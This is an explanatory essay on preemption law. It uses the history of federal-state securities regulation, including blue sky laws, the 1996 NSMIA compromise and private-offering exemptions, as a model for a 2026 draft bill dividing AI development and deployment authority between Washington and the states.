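# Dividing federal and state authority over AI along the lines of securities regulation

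## What it means to divide authority between Washington and the states

Congress and the state legislatures can regulate the same business at the same time. A company that sells shares or makes cars may answer to a federal agency and to officials in every state where it has customers. When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can also bar the states from regulating all or part of a subject before any conflict arises. In both cases federal law displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption.

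Congress has taken away part of the states' authority over securities. For most of the twentieth century, a company that wanted to sell stock nationwide dealt with both the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and state securities offices. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 (NSMIA) ended most state review of nationally traded securities but left the states their power to prosecute fraud. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would divide authority over artificial intelligence in a similar way. Washington would govern how companies develop AI models, while the states would keep authority over consumer protection and the conduct of those who use the models.

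### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption takes three forms, which Adkins, Pepper and Sykes describe in *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer. The plainest is express preemption, in which Congress writes into a statute which state laws it overrides. For example, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred the states from making rules relating to airline "rates, routes, or services" (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025).

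Field preemption does not require Congress to say that it is displacing state law. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. The usual example is from 1941, when the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required foreigners to register with the state and carry a state card, because Congress had already created a complete registration system. In such a field, even a state rule that agrees with federal law is preempted. In 2012 the Court struck down an Arizona provision that only made violating the federal registration rule a state crime as well.

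The simplest case of conflict preemption is a state law that nobody can obey without breaking a federal one. The Supreme Court gave the example of a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids selling those with less than 8%. Courts also find a conflict when a company could obey both laws but the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to achieve. This "obstacle" version gives judges a lot of discretion. Justice Clarence Thomas has called for abandoning it, though Adkins and colleagues described that as a minority view on the Court in 2023.

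How much state law Congress displaces depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. For example, the federal statute on real-estate closings overrides inconsistent state laws, but a state law that protects consumers better does not count as inconsistent. A ceiling bars states from adding to the federal requirements. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court relied on those words to strike down California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both sets of rules.

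A ceiling on state law with no federal rule to replace it would leave the subject unregulated. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress handled technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that it typically replaced the state laws it displaced with federal rules. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private parties in it.

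Most preemption statutes also list powers that the states keep. This list is called a savings clause (or, in some bills, a rule of construction), but courts can still find a listed power preempted if its use would obstruct federal policy. Under the savings clause in the federal car-safety statute, meeting the federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff sued because her car had no driver's-side airbag. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not expressly preempt her claim, partly because of the savings clause. But it held that the claim was still preempted because it would have obstructed a federal policy of letting carmakers introduce a mix of safety devices gradually.

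Generally applicable state laws, such as bans on deceptive trade practices, tend to survive federal preemption better than state laws aimed at an industry that Congress regulates. Courts have sometimes allowed them to operate in federally regulated fields because they do not single out that industry. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed state antitrust claims against natural-gas pipelines because the antitrust law in question applied to all businesses. A bargain that leaves the states only their general laws can therefore still leave them broad authority.

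### Blue sky laws and merit review before 1996

The states regulated securities first. Cox and Hazen's *Investor Protection* recounts that the courts had failed to prevent or redress a run of fraudulent stock promotions at the turn of the twentieth century. In response, Kansas passed the first American securities statute in 1911. Such laws soon became known as "blue sky laws". A Supreme Court opinion quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* traced the name to speculative schemes with no more behind them than "so many feet of blue sky".

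Besides punishing lies, Kansas officials could refuse to let a company sell its securities if they found its business plan or contracts "unfair, unjust, inequitable or oppressive", as quoted in the North Carolina Secretary of State's history of these laws. They could also refuse if the securities seemed unlikely to pay buyers a fair return. Under this approach, called merit review, a regulator can turn down a company that has hidden nothing because it considers the offering a bad deal for the buyer. Under a disclosure system, by contrast, the regulator checks that the company has told investors the truth about the risks and leaves the decision to them.

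Within about two years of the Kansas law, more than half of the country's legislatures were considering bills of their own, and Ohio, Michigan and South Dakota had passed laws modeled on it. Securities firms sued. According to the SEC Historical Society, they argued that the statutes interfered with interstate commerce and denied them due process. The Supreme Court sided with the states, and every state eventually adopted a law of this kind.

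State laws did not stop the frauds, which a salesman could commit from across a state line, and after the crash of 1929 Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933. It chose disclosure. It also left the state systems standing: Section 18 of the Act was a savings clause that preserved the jurisdiction of state securities commissions. In the vocabulary above, federal disclosure was a floor, and a state could add whatever it liked on top, merit review included. (In 1996 Congress rewrote the same Section 18 into a preemption clause.)

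A company raising money had to clear its offering with the SEC and, separately, with dozens of states. Some states, as Jennings explained in *The Demise of State Blue Sky Laws* (1986), accepted an offering once it had passed federal registration. Others also put it through merit review. About 40 states did merit review, according to a 1997 SEC report cited in a footnote by the law professor Rutheford Campbell. That count is a rough guide to the earlier period, because it postdates NSMIA and comes from a report on the offerings that remained with the states, but a 1986 bar association report had also found merit language in a majority of state statutes.

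Apple Computer faced this system when it first sold shares to the public in December 1980. Massachusetts refused to allow the sale because it judged the stock "too risky", Cole reported in *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple* (1980) for the New York Times. Apple did not try to sell in Illinois because of that state's strict rules. In all, the stock was not offered in 20 states, in some because of regulatory difficulties and in others because few buyers seemed likely. Texas allowed the sale after an extensive review, though its director of securities registration called the decision "a close call".

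Massachusetts refused Apple's offering under rules meant to weed out high-flying stocks without solid earnings. Apple had earned $11.7 million in its latest fiscal year. The offering price of $22 a share valued the company at about $1.2 billion, or roughly a hundred times those earnings, so a regulator charged with judging whether the price was fair had grounds to refuse. The R Street Institute's *‘If we had it to do over again, we would have barred Genentech’* takes its title from a Massachusetts official's remark to the Wall Street Journal that week about Genentech, a biotechnology company whose stock had swung wildly after going on sale two months earlier. R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, treats the episode as a warning to officials who think they can pick winners.

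The Apple story is weak evidence against merit review. One very successful stock among those that regulators refused doesn't show how the others performed, and a fair test would have to count the losses that investors avoided. The patchwork of state decisions also did Apple little harm. The company and its early investors sold five million shares for $110 million, the price closed the first day at $28.75, and Cole called the state refusals more an embarrassment than a problem. The episode does show that under this system fifty officials, each with a veto over sales in one state, could look at the same documents and reach different answers.

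The general argument for a national rule rests on cost. Nichols, in *The Importance of Selective Federal Preemption in the U.S. Securities Regulatory Framework*, argues that too much fragmentation makes capital expensive and leads companies to raise it abroad. She still wants to keep the states in the system because they can bring fraud cases that the SEC lacks the resources to pursue. She calls them "local cops on the securities beat", a phrase from testimony by Christine Bruenn, then president of the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), the body of state and provincial regulators.

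### The line proposed for AI

Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, seeking comment before introducing the bill. For three years after enactment, it would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

The definition of development that Bullock quotes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) covers what a developer does to a model before deploying it. This includes setting the training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it or otherwise substantially changing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), testing it, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. Deployment is whatever happens at or after release. The states would keep their authority over all of the activities the draft lists here, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes as the "implementation,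 deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of an AI system, product or service.

If a laboratory trains a language model and a bank uses it to screen mortgage applications, the laboratory's choice of training methods and its safety tests before release would fall under federal authority. The bank's treatment of applicants and the laboratory's advertising of the model to the bank would fall under state authority. The same company can therefore be subject to both authorities, each for different activities.

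In preemption law, this is an express ceiling on state regulation of development, with a savings clause. The clause also covers generally applicable laws and common-law remedies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives civil rights, workplace protection, copyright and consumer privacy as examples of the general laws that would survive, and product-liability suits as an example of the remedies. In return, the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists new federal duties for developers of frontier models, which the draft defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers would have to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards office. These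 duties would apply only to frontier developers, but the ceiling would cover the development of every AI model.

The case for federal authority over AI development is partly economic. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a large model costs a great deal to build but little to serve to each additional customer, and that developers sell much the same product everywhere. Such a market benefits from uniform rules and loses little by giving up local variety. The sponsors make the same point in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an op-ed for Bloomberg Government, where they describe the most advanced systems as "built in one state and used in all 50". Bullock adds that the states are poorly equipped to judge whether a frontier model could help someone mount a serious cyberattack, because they have few of the technical staff this requires and no national-security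 role.

Uses of AI, by contrast, fall within subjects such as mortgage lending and traffic, which states have long regulated and where they already have local knowledge and officials. Fu and Phillips-Robins think that local experiment can serve people well there. They borrow from economics the principle that a problem should be handled by the most local government that can manage it and bear the full effects of its own decisions. A bad state rule on landlords' use of AI would mostly hurt that state, but a bad state rule on training models may hurt everyone.

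These arguments are about which government is better suited to a task, but that government may still not do it well. Bullock, who favors a federal framework, concedes that the Commerce Department might not make the work a priority, given its secretary's skepticism about AI safety concerns. The line is also less clear than the mortgage example suggests. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably count as regulating deployment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but a court would have more trouble classifying the law if complying with it meant retraining the model before release.

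### Three questions for any division

Anyone judging a division of federal and state authority, in securities or in AI, can ask who set the boundary, what ended up on the wrong side of it, and whether anyone enforced the law on each side.

It matters who draws the line between federal and state authority, because the regulated businesses usually help draw it. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal action is most likely when an industry fears the growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. Food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt state nutrition labels for that reason, and they eventually got a tough federal rule that states could enforce but not alter. A different negotiation might have produced a weak rule and no role for the states. Judges also draw part of the line wherever Congress has used words untested in court.

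Matters can cross the line between federal and state authority in either direction. A company may structure its business to fall on the side with the lighter rules. A state attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer-protection law, may use a general ban on deception to reach conduct that Congress meant to remove from state control. A court may also find, as in *Geier*, that federal policy blocks a claim that the statute appeared to preserve.

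Enforcement is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a statute can allocate a power that no one ever uses. In 1984 the Supreme Court let stand a punitive award to a worker contaminated with plutonium, even though the regulation of nuclear safety is reserved to the federal government. Congress had provided no federal remedy for such injuries, and the justices found it "difficult to believe" that it would have closed the state courts to victims without saying so. A court can preserve a remedy this way, but it cannot supply the investigators and budget that a regulator needs, whether that is a federal agency that gained power or a state office that kept it.

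## The 1996 securities settlement and how it was negotiated

In July 1995 Representative Jack Fields, a Texas Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for securities, opened the negotiation by introducing the Capital Markets Deregulation and Liberalization Act (H.R. 2131). The bill would have left the states far less authority than they finally kept. Many of the businesses that wanted preemption, and the SEC, which stood to gain from it, asked for less preemption than Fields had proposed. Less than fifteen months after the bill was introduced, President Clinton signed NSMIA, which by then had almost no opponents in Congress.

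### The Fields bill

H.R. 2131 would have exempted almost all SEC-registered securities from state registration, along with most securities that federal law excused from registering. The states would have kept authority over offerings confined to a single state and offerings by "blank check" companies, which raise money without a specific business plan. The SEC would have gained exclusive jurisdiction over mutual funds and investment advisers. States could still have licensed brokers, but only through a central national system and on terms close to the federal ones.

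Fields proposed preemption as part of a much larger package that would also have repealed most of the federal disclosure rules for corporate takeovers, repealed a 1939 law that protects bondholders, and cut the SEC from five commissioners to three.

Fields had expected Wall Street to be grateful for the bill, but executives rebuffed it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *How Fields’ Dream to Cozy Up to Wall Street Backfired* (1995). They wanted some specific reforms but worried that such a sweeping bill would shake confidence in American markets and provoke a backlash that would defeat those reforms too. Fields's staff had added to the trouble by consulting no outsiders while drafting the bill and giving the SEC and state regulators no warning before he filed it. A former aide then told business clients, on a call that someone taped and leaked, that the bill was a gesture to Wall Street and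 unlikely to pass.

NASAA saw the bill as an attempt to end state oversight of securities firms. Its members could point out that state officials had taken the early lead against frauds in penny stocks (very cheap, thinly traded shares) and in limited partnerships sold by Prudential Securities. Some large customers of the securities industry also objected. Esser, in *Congress eyes weakening investor protections*, warned the officials who invest state and local government money that the bill would weaken laws protecting them and their taxpayers.

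By September Fields was backing down. He told the newspaper that he had only meant "to get the debate going" and that he would meet with the states to find a compromise.

### What the SEC was willing to take

Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, did not oppose preemption as such. In an October 1995 letter to the head of the Securities Industry Association, the brokers' trade body, Levitt (1995) wrote that they already agreed on much of the bill and that he had promised Fields the SEC's help with the rest. The same month, he told a NASAA audience that some accounts of mutual-fund regulation "sound like Kafka", because several states could impose investment limits that conflicted with federal law and with one another. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body, quoted the remark in its case for national regulation.

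Levitt set out a full position before Fields's subcommittee on November 30, in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995). He said dual regulation was "not the system that Congress -- or the Commission -- would design today". Securities firms had to register staff and some offerings in 52 jurisdictions and could be examined by each. But he said state regulators often spotted trouble first, and he wanted Congress to begin with what the parties could agree on.

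He proposed that states should no longer be able to block mutual funds that met federal requirements, because the SEC already regulated how funds were run as well as what they disclosed. He also proposed that the states take over examinations of small investment advisers, because the SEC could not keep up with them. For listed stocks, he said Congress could write into federal law an exemption that most states already granted. He wanted both federal and state registration to continue for types of offering that had a history of abuse and were sold mainly to ordinary investors. He also wanted the states to keep their fees at the current level.

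Levitt told the subcommittee that preempting state enforcement was generally inappropriate. In its comments on the bill, the SEC also identified a problem with the fraud clause. As the agency read it, a state could enforce its own fraud law in an exempted offering only if the conduct also violated the main antifraud section of the federal Securities Act. States with broader fraud laws could not have enforced the broader parts in those offerings. If the clause instead allowed states to enforce federal law directly, it was unsettled whether their cases would bind the SEC or which courts would hear them.

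NASAA's president, Dee Harris, testified five days later, on the same day as the leaders of the brokers' and mutual funds' trade associations. Most of Levitt's list eventually became law, which suggests that the SEC did more than either the industry or the states to set the boundary.

### From a private meeting to a signed Act

Fields, the bill's Republican sponsor, and its Democratic critics settled their main differences in one evening in March 1996. Fields spent two hours in his office with Edward Markey of Massachusetts, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, going through every issue in turn and looking for common ground. Markey recalled that they had been "on different planets" at the start. The Los Angeles Times article *Moderate Securities Reform Bill Emerges* described this meeting as the central event in crafting the compromise, and both men said much the same on the House floor (Congressional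 Record, 1996).

The negotiations produced a new bill, H.R. 3005. It dropped the takeover repeal and the cut in commissioners, and called only for an SEC study of the bondholder law. It also replaced the blanket exemption from state registration with defined categories of covered securities, and it let the states enforce their own fraud laws. The subcommittee approved it 25 to 0 on March 7. The House passed an amended version 407 to 8 on June 19, as Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 1115* (1996) records.

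In the Senate, Phil Gramm, Alfonse D'Amato, Christopher Dodd and two colleagues had introduced their own bill, S. 1815, in May. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs approved it 16 to 0 on the day of the House vote and explained it in *The Securities Investment Promotion Act of 1996* (1996). The two bills agreed on listed stocks, mutual funds and wealthy investors. They differed on private placements, which are sales to selected buyers without SEC registration. The House bill would have preempted state registration of many of these, while the Senate committee deliberately did not address the question. The Senate bill also divided investment advisers between the SEC and the states by size.

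On June 27 the Senate substituted its own text for the House's, which sent the two versions to a conference of negotiators from both chambers. Little happened over the summer. Fields complained that the Senate had hardly engaged until the last week of September and had been "more of an obstacle than an asset". The negotiators finished on Saturday, September 28, with members waiting to pass a spending bill and go home. They kept the House's treatment of private placements and the Senate's division of advisers.

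The House agreed to the conference text of the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 by voice vote that evening, so the 407 to 8 tally usually cited for the Act is from the House vote on the June version. The Senate passed the Act by unanimous consent (Denos 1997, *Blue and Gray Skies*), and Clinton signed it on October 11.

Such lopsided votes show that no organized group with influence in Congress still had a strong reason to oppose the bill, but members may not have studied the categories. Fields acknowledged that the short floor debate did not do justice to the bill.

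### What became exclusively federal

NSMIA's new Section 18 of the Securities Act bars states from directly or indirectly requiring registration of a covered security, imposing conditions on its offering because of its merits, or, generally, dictating what its offering documents contain. This express limit on state authority applies to four categories of security.

The first category is stock listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or the main tier of Nasdaq. The SEC can add other exchanges whose listing standards it finds substantially similar. A listed company's bonds qualify too, along with any other security that ranks equal to or above its listed stock. This category changed little, because almost every state already exempted such companies. In estimates printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *Securities Amendments of 1996* (1996), the Congressional Budget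 Office (CBO) found only a few states that did not, and put their lost fees at about $5 million a year.

The Act's larger change was to make the SEC the only regulator that reviews a mutual fund's registration. The industry had grown from 68 funds with about $400 million in 1940 to more than 5,500 funds with over $3 trillion, and nearly a third of American households owned shares in one. A fund sells new shares continuously, so it never finishes registering. The Senate committee called state registration a "crazy quilt" and cited industry testimony that the states used up to sixteen different approaches, and that some funds responded by selling only to residents of certain states.

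Even so, a CBO survey of state regulators found that only about a dozen states, with a few staff each, actively reviewed and commented on disclosure documents. Funds had to bear the cost of filing everywhere, though most states did not give the documents a second review.

The third category covers sales to "qualified purchasers", a term Congress left the SEC to define. The House committee reasoned that sophisticated investors can protect themselves without help from the states. It suggested a definition no stricter than one elsewhere in its bill, which required an individual to own $10 million in securities, and it told the SEC to act promptly. The category was empty until the SEC wrote a rule. Congress therefore let a federal agency move part of the boundary between federal and state authority without another vote.

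The last category covers securities and transactions that federal law already exempts from SEC registration. It includes much of the ordinary resale of securities between investors, municipal bonds outside the issuer's home state, and private placements made under SEC rules, of which Rule 506 became the most important. In this category, the federal government took away the states' power to review offerings that it does not review itself.

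The House committee's version had one more category, which the Act omits. It would have preempted state registration of SEC-registered offerings by companies with more than $10 million in assets and two years of audited accounts, even if no exchange listed their stock. It excluded penny stocks, blank check companies, partnerships and companies whose officers had a record of securities misconduct. Without this category, a medium-sized company selling unlisted stock to the public remained subject to both the SEC and the states.

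### What the states kept

The savings clause in Section 18 preserves the power of state securities officials to investigate and prosecute fraud or deceit, and unlawful conduct by brokers, in connection with any security, including covered securities. A state can therefore still sue a mutual fund for lying about its shares, even though it can no longer stop the fund from selling them.

The committees knew that a state regulator could use its power over fraud to bring back the review they were abolishing. For example, the regulator could declare every prospectus misleading unless it carried a warning that the state had drafted. The House committee wrote that the bill ruled this out, because a state could not cite its fraud law as a reason to demand a particular disclosure. But if a state won a case alleging that a prospectus contained false financial data, a court order could restrict the use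 of that prospectus in the state.

The distinction depends on whether the state is enforcing a general prohibition against a particular defendant or setting terms for everyone in advance. During the final debate, Markey asked Fields to confirm that the managers did not intend to limit or alter any state law on fraud, including brokers' sales practices, and Fields did. The conferees' written statement also preserved the states' police power, but it denied them any authority to comment on offering documents, before or after their use. Neither passage covers a fraud case that ends in a settlement changing how a whole industry operates, an issue the states and the securities firms would later dispute.

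States also kept full authority, including merit review, over offerings outside the covered categories, which were mostly smaller, regional and single-state offerings. States continued to license brokers and their sales staff, and they gained primary responsibility for investment advisers below an asset threshold.

The Act bars states from setting requirements for brokers' capital, record-keeping or financial reporting that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In return, the SEC must consult the states periodically on whether the federal requirements are adequate. The Act also allows brokers' sales staff to serve an existing client who is traveling in a state where the staff are not licensed. This small concession made enforcement somewhat harder. The CBO pointed out that some states, which had previously needed to prove only that a salesperson had no license, would now also have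 to prove that the exemption did not apply.

### Why the fees mattered

The Act lets states charge issuers a fee on most offerings of covered securities, even though states can no longer review those offerings. States may also require the issuer to send them a copy of what it files with the SEC, for information only, which lawyers call a notice filing. Listed securities are exempt from both the filing and the fee, as they already were in most states.

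The sums were large for state securities offices. The CBO estimated that these fees brought the states between $210 million and $240 million a year. By comparison, the SEC asked Congress for $317 million to run the whole agency in fiscal 1997.

NASAA and several state regulators feared that states would lose this fee revenue by accident. Many state statutes charged a fee for registering a security, so if federal law abolished the registration, an issuer could argue in court that it owed nothing. The House committee added a clause that let states keep collecting fees at existing rates until their legislatures could rewrite the statutes. The final Act also let states, for three years, require registration from any issuer that refused to pay.

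The fees also affected the bill's progress in Congress. On June 6, 1996, the CBO estimated that H.R. 3005 would cost the states more than $125 million a year in lost fees. Under a 1995 law on unfunded mandates, a bill is open to a procedural objection if it would cost state and local governments more than a set amount, which was then $50 million a year. The drafters made what the CBO described as a technical change to the scope of the preemption, and on June 12 the CBO lowered its estimate to about $15 million. The House passed the bill a week later.

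Under the settlement, states stopped reviewing fund documents but kept most of the fees attached to that work. The CBO expected them to save little on staff, because so few of their employees had done the reviews, but the fees could now pay for other work. The Senate committee hoped that states would use the money to strengthen their antifraud programs. The Act did not require this, so a legislature could spend the fees on unrelated purposes such as roads.

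The funds kept paying fees to state regulators who no longer reviewed their documents. They accepted this in exchange for a single national review, and the securities industry got lower federal fees instead. Thomas Bliley, the Republican who chaired the House Commerce Committee, told the House that the SEC collected more than twice what it cost to run, and that the Act would cut its fees by $850 million over ten years.

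### The federal regulator in 1996

When the states gave way in 1996, the SEC had been regulating securities for more than sixty years. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governed how companies sold stock and what they disclosed afterwards. Two 1940 statutes covered investment advisers and investment companies, which include mutual funds. The SEC had also developed detailed rules, standard forms and an electronic filing system called EDGAR. More than 12,000 public companies used the markets it supervised, and issuers registered over $800 billion of securities with it in 1994.

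The SEC also had help from self-regulatory organizations, industry bodies that wrote and enforced rules for their members under its supervision. One of them, the National Association of Securities Dealers, reviewed the advertising of funds that made up about 90 percent of the industry. The House committee gave this as a reason for thinking that state review of funds added little.

The SEC's capacity to inspect was much weaker than its rules. Levitt (1996) described "a modest staff and limited resources" when requesting the $317 million. The Senate committee's figures imply a budget of roughly $300 million at the time, of which $3 million paid for the office that analyzed the economic effects of the SEC's rules. For several months in 1995, only two of the commission's five seats were filled. The SEC's fees far exceeded its costs, but Congress did not let it spend the money.

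About 22,500 investment advisers had registered with the SEC, more than six times as many as in 1980, and the agency examined the smaller ones once every 44 years on average. The Senate committee called this "virtually no regulation at all" and worried that advisers who advertised their SEC registration were giving clients a false sense of security.

Federal regulation was strong in the areas where the states lost the most authority. Mutual funds and listed companies already had federal disclosure rules, a federal reviewer and an industry body overseeing them. The SEC had rules for small advisers but too few examiners, and Congress moved the work of overseeing them to the states. Private placements were an exception, because the states lost their review even though the SEC had none to replace it.

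### Who got what

By the autumn of 1996 each of the main parties could claim a success. Nichols quotes the Securities Industry Association as saying that the Act would clear away "regulatory underbrush" without weakening investor protection. The president of the Investment Company Institute was pleased that funds would have uniform national regulation for the first time, and said that state regulators could now concentrate on abuses.

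| Party | Wanted | Got | Did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | One national regulator | Review by the SEC alone; easier advertising rules | Relief from state fees |
| Brokers | Fewer overlapping state rules | A federal ceiling on capital and record-keeping rules | Freedom from state licensing; protection from claims by institutional clients |
| SEC | A clearer division of work, with the states still enforcing | Broad power to grant exemptions; fewer small advisers to examine | Full freedom over how it weighs economic effects when making rules |
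| State regulators | Continued oversight of securities firms | Fraud cases, broker licensing, fees, small advisers, smaller offerings | Review of funds and other covered securities |
| House Democrats | Protection for small investors | The fraud clause; more SEC access to fund records; a telephone line for checking advisers' disciplinary history | Stricter rules for investment advisers |

The Democrats were the most disappointed. John Dingell of Michigan, their senior member on the Commerce Committee, supported the Act but told the House that it had missed a chance to give the SEC the means to stop "scoundrels, crooks, swindlers" among advisers, and he blamed the Senate. Markey was more positive and pointed to an authorization of $20 million to enforce the law on advisers, though he conceded that Congress still had to appropriate the money.

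NASAA, which had fought the Fields bill, later cited NSMIA as evidence that Congress wanted federal and state regulators to make rules cooperatively. The final Act supports that reading better than the original bill did.

### Early criticism from both sides

Supporters of a national market thought Congress had helped the wrong companies. An issuer listed on the New York Stock Exchange received an exemption that nearly every state had already given it. A small company selling unlisted stock to the public still had to satisfy the SEC and every state where it wanted buyers, and it had less money to cover the legal costs. Denos argued in 1997 that the Act showed why state securities law should be uniform.

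In the 1996 Act, Congress ordered the SEC to report within a year on how much state rules for non-covered securities still differed and what the differences cost issuers, including small businesses. The House committee also urged the SEC to double the $5 million limit on some small offerings, including those under Regulation A, a simplified form of public offering.

One defense of leaving small issuers with the states was that fraud was more common among them. That is a poor reason to deny the exemption to a company with $10 million in assets, audited accounts and officers with clean records. The House committee agreed that penny stocks, blank check companies and partnerships had produced a disproportionate share of the fraud, but the exempt category that Congress omitted had already excluded all three.

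The opposite complaint was that the Act removed a useful check. A state reviewer could stop a bad offering before anyone bought it, whereas a prosecutor usually acts after investors have lost their money. Defenders of dual regulation had argued since the 1980s that a second regulator was worth the duplication because it might catch what the first missed.

The states' best-known successes, the penny-stock and Prudential cases, were crackdowns on fraud, which NSMIA allowed states to continue. Those cases are good evidence for keeping state investigators, but they provide little evidence about whether merit review of mutual funds protected anyone. The SEC's record with small advisers was stronger evidence for the critics because it showed that exclusive federal authority did not guarantee federal oversight. A business could be registered with a respected federal agency for decades without a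 visit from an examiner.

The settlement lasted because the states mostly gave up reviews that a functioning federal regulator already did, and because they kept their prosecutors and their income. It was weakest where Congress removed a state power without asking whether a federal agency would do the same work.

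## Exempt offerings: where review disappeared and the federal category grew

A company that sells shares privately under the SEC's Rule 506 can raise any amount of money without a regulator first reviewing its documents. The rule exempts the sale from SEC registration, and states cannot review it because, as SEC staff guidance confirms, securities sold under the rule are covered securities.

Rule 506 limits who may buy. Under Rule 506(b), the usual form, a company may not advertise. It may sell to any number of "accredited investors" and to no more than 35 other people. To be accredited, an individual generally needs a high income or a net worth of more than $1 million, not counting their home. The SEC set the $1 million figure in 1982 and has never raised it for inflation. About 13% of Americans now qualify, according to the SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business*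 for fiscal 2025. Since 2013, Rule 506(c) has also let companies advertise to the general public, as long as every buyer is accredited.

The company sends the SEC a short notice, Form D, within 15 days after the first sale, so the SEC and the states usually learn of the offering after selling has begun. States can ask for a copy of the notice and a fee.

In 2025, companies and funds raised $2.4 trillion through 34,553 offerings under Regulation D, the group of rules that contains Rule 506. That was up from $2.1 trillion in 2024, according to SEC figures reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research site. *Public & Private Offerings* (2026) reported from the same statistics that the 374 initial public offerings in 2025 raised just over $70 billion.

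The $2.4 trillion overstates how much ordinary savers have at stake. According to the staff report, investment funds raised about $2 trillion under Rule 506, while operating companies raised only about $400 billion. Most of that $2 trillion went to funds that may sell only to investors much richer than the accredited-investor test requires. The Regulation D total also leaves out some private sales. Mayer Brown's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that investment banks often prefer to rely directly on the statute's exemption for private sales rather than Rule 506.

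### One $5 million offering, four combinations of reviewers

Suppose a restaurant chain wants to raise $5 million from investors in ten states. If it uses Rule 506, no regulator reviews the offering in advance.

Rule 504 exempts offerings of up to $10 million a year. The SEC does not review these offerings either, but they are not covered securities. Each of the ten states can therefore require the chain to register the offering unless that state has its own exemption, and a state with merit review can refuse the offering as unfair.

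The chain could also use Regulation A. It would file an offering statement and wait for SEC staff to "qualify" it before selling anything. Regulation A has two tiers, and a $5 million offering fits either. Tier 1 allows up to $20 million a year and leaves state review in place, so the chain could face eleven reviewers. Tier 2 allows up to $75 million and preempts state review, so only the SEC would review the offering.

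| Route | SEC review before sale | State review before sale | Who may buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | None | None | Accredited investors and up to 35 others |
| Rule 504 | None | Each state, unless it grants an exemption | Depends largely on state rules |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 | Yes | Each state, unless it grants an exemption | Anyone |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | Yes | None | Anyone, but people who are not accredited face a spending cap |

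The business and its risks are the same in every row, but the chain's choice of form determines how many regulators look at them.

Most companies choose Rule 506. Operating companies raised roughly $400 billion under it, compared with $1.2 billion under Regulation A and $300 million under Rule 504, according to the staff report. Avoiding review explains only part of this gap, because Rule 506 has no upper limit and large private companies could not fit their offerings within the limits of the other two. But those limits don't explain the choice for a company that needs only $5 million, which can use any of the three.

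### Frauds, lawsuits and a failed repair

State regulators cite iCap, a real-estate business that operated in Washington State, as an example of what advance review can catch. NASAA (2026) told the SEC in a comment letter that iCap had allegedly relied on federal exemptions before it applied to register an offering with both the SEC and the state. The SEC cleared the offering in 2020, but state examiners refused to because they concluded that iCap could not make the payments it was promising investors.

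iCap turned out to be a $250 million Ponzi scheme, which used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, adds that iCap withdrew its application and assured Washington that it would not sell the notes there. It sold at least $238,000 of them to Washington residents anyway.

Opponents of preemption chose this example, and one case cannot show how common fraud is in exempt offerings. But the case does show that an examiner who asks whether a borrower can repay may find problems that a disclosure review is not designed to find. In a Rule 506 offering, no official asks that question before the sale. The $238,000 also shows that a state's refusal may not stop a company that is willing to lie.

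Courts have disagreed about what a company must do to avoid state registration. In *Temple v. Gorman* (2002), a federal district court in Florida held that the company only had to offer its securities under Rule 506, whether or not it met the rule's conditions. On that view, a company could sell to too many unaccredited investors, lose its federal exemption and still not have to register with the states.

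The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected that reading in *Brown v. Earthboard Sports USA, Inc.* (2007). It held that an offering must actually qualify for the exemption before federal law displaces state law, as Casemine's *NSMIA Preemption Requires Valid Federal Exemption* explains. Clinton Brown, an investor, had sued the company, a financial adviser and others, and the court found too little evidence that Earthboard had respected the limit on unaccredited investors or given them audited accounts. In 2008 the Minnesota Supreme Court also held that an offering must actually qualify.

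*Brown* fits the wording of Rule 506 better. The rule, as printed in the eCFR's *Exemption for limited offers and sales without regard to dollar amount*, protects only sales "that satisfy the conditions". The decision gives investors a practical remedy, because under many state laws the buyer of an illegally unregistered security can demand a refund without proving fraud. But no court decides whether the offering qualified until someone sues, after the sale.

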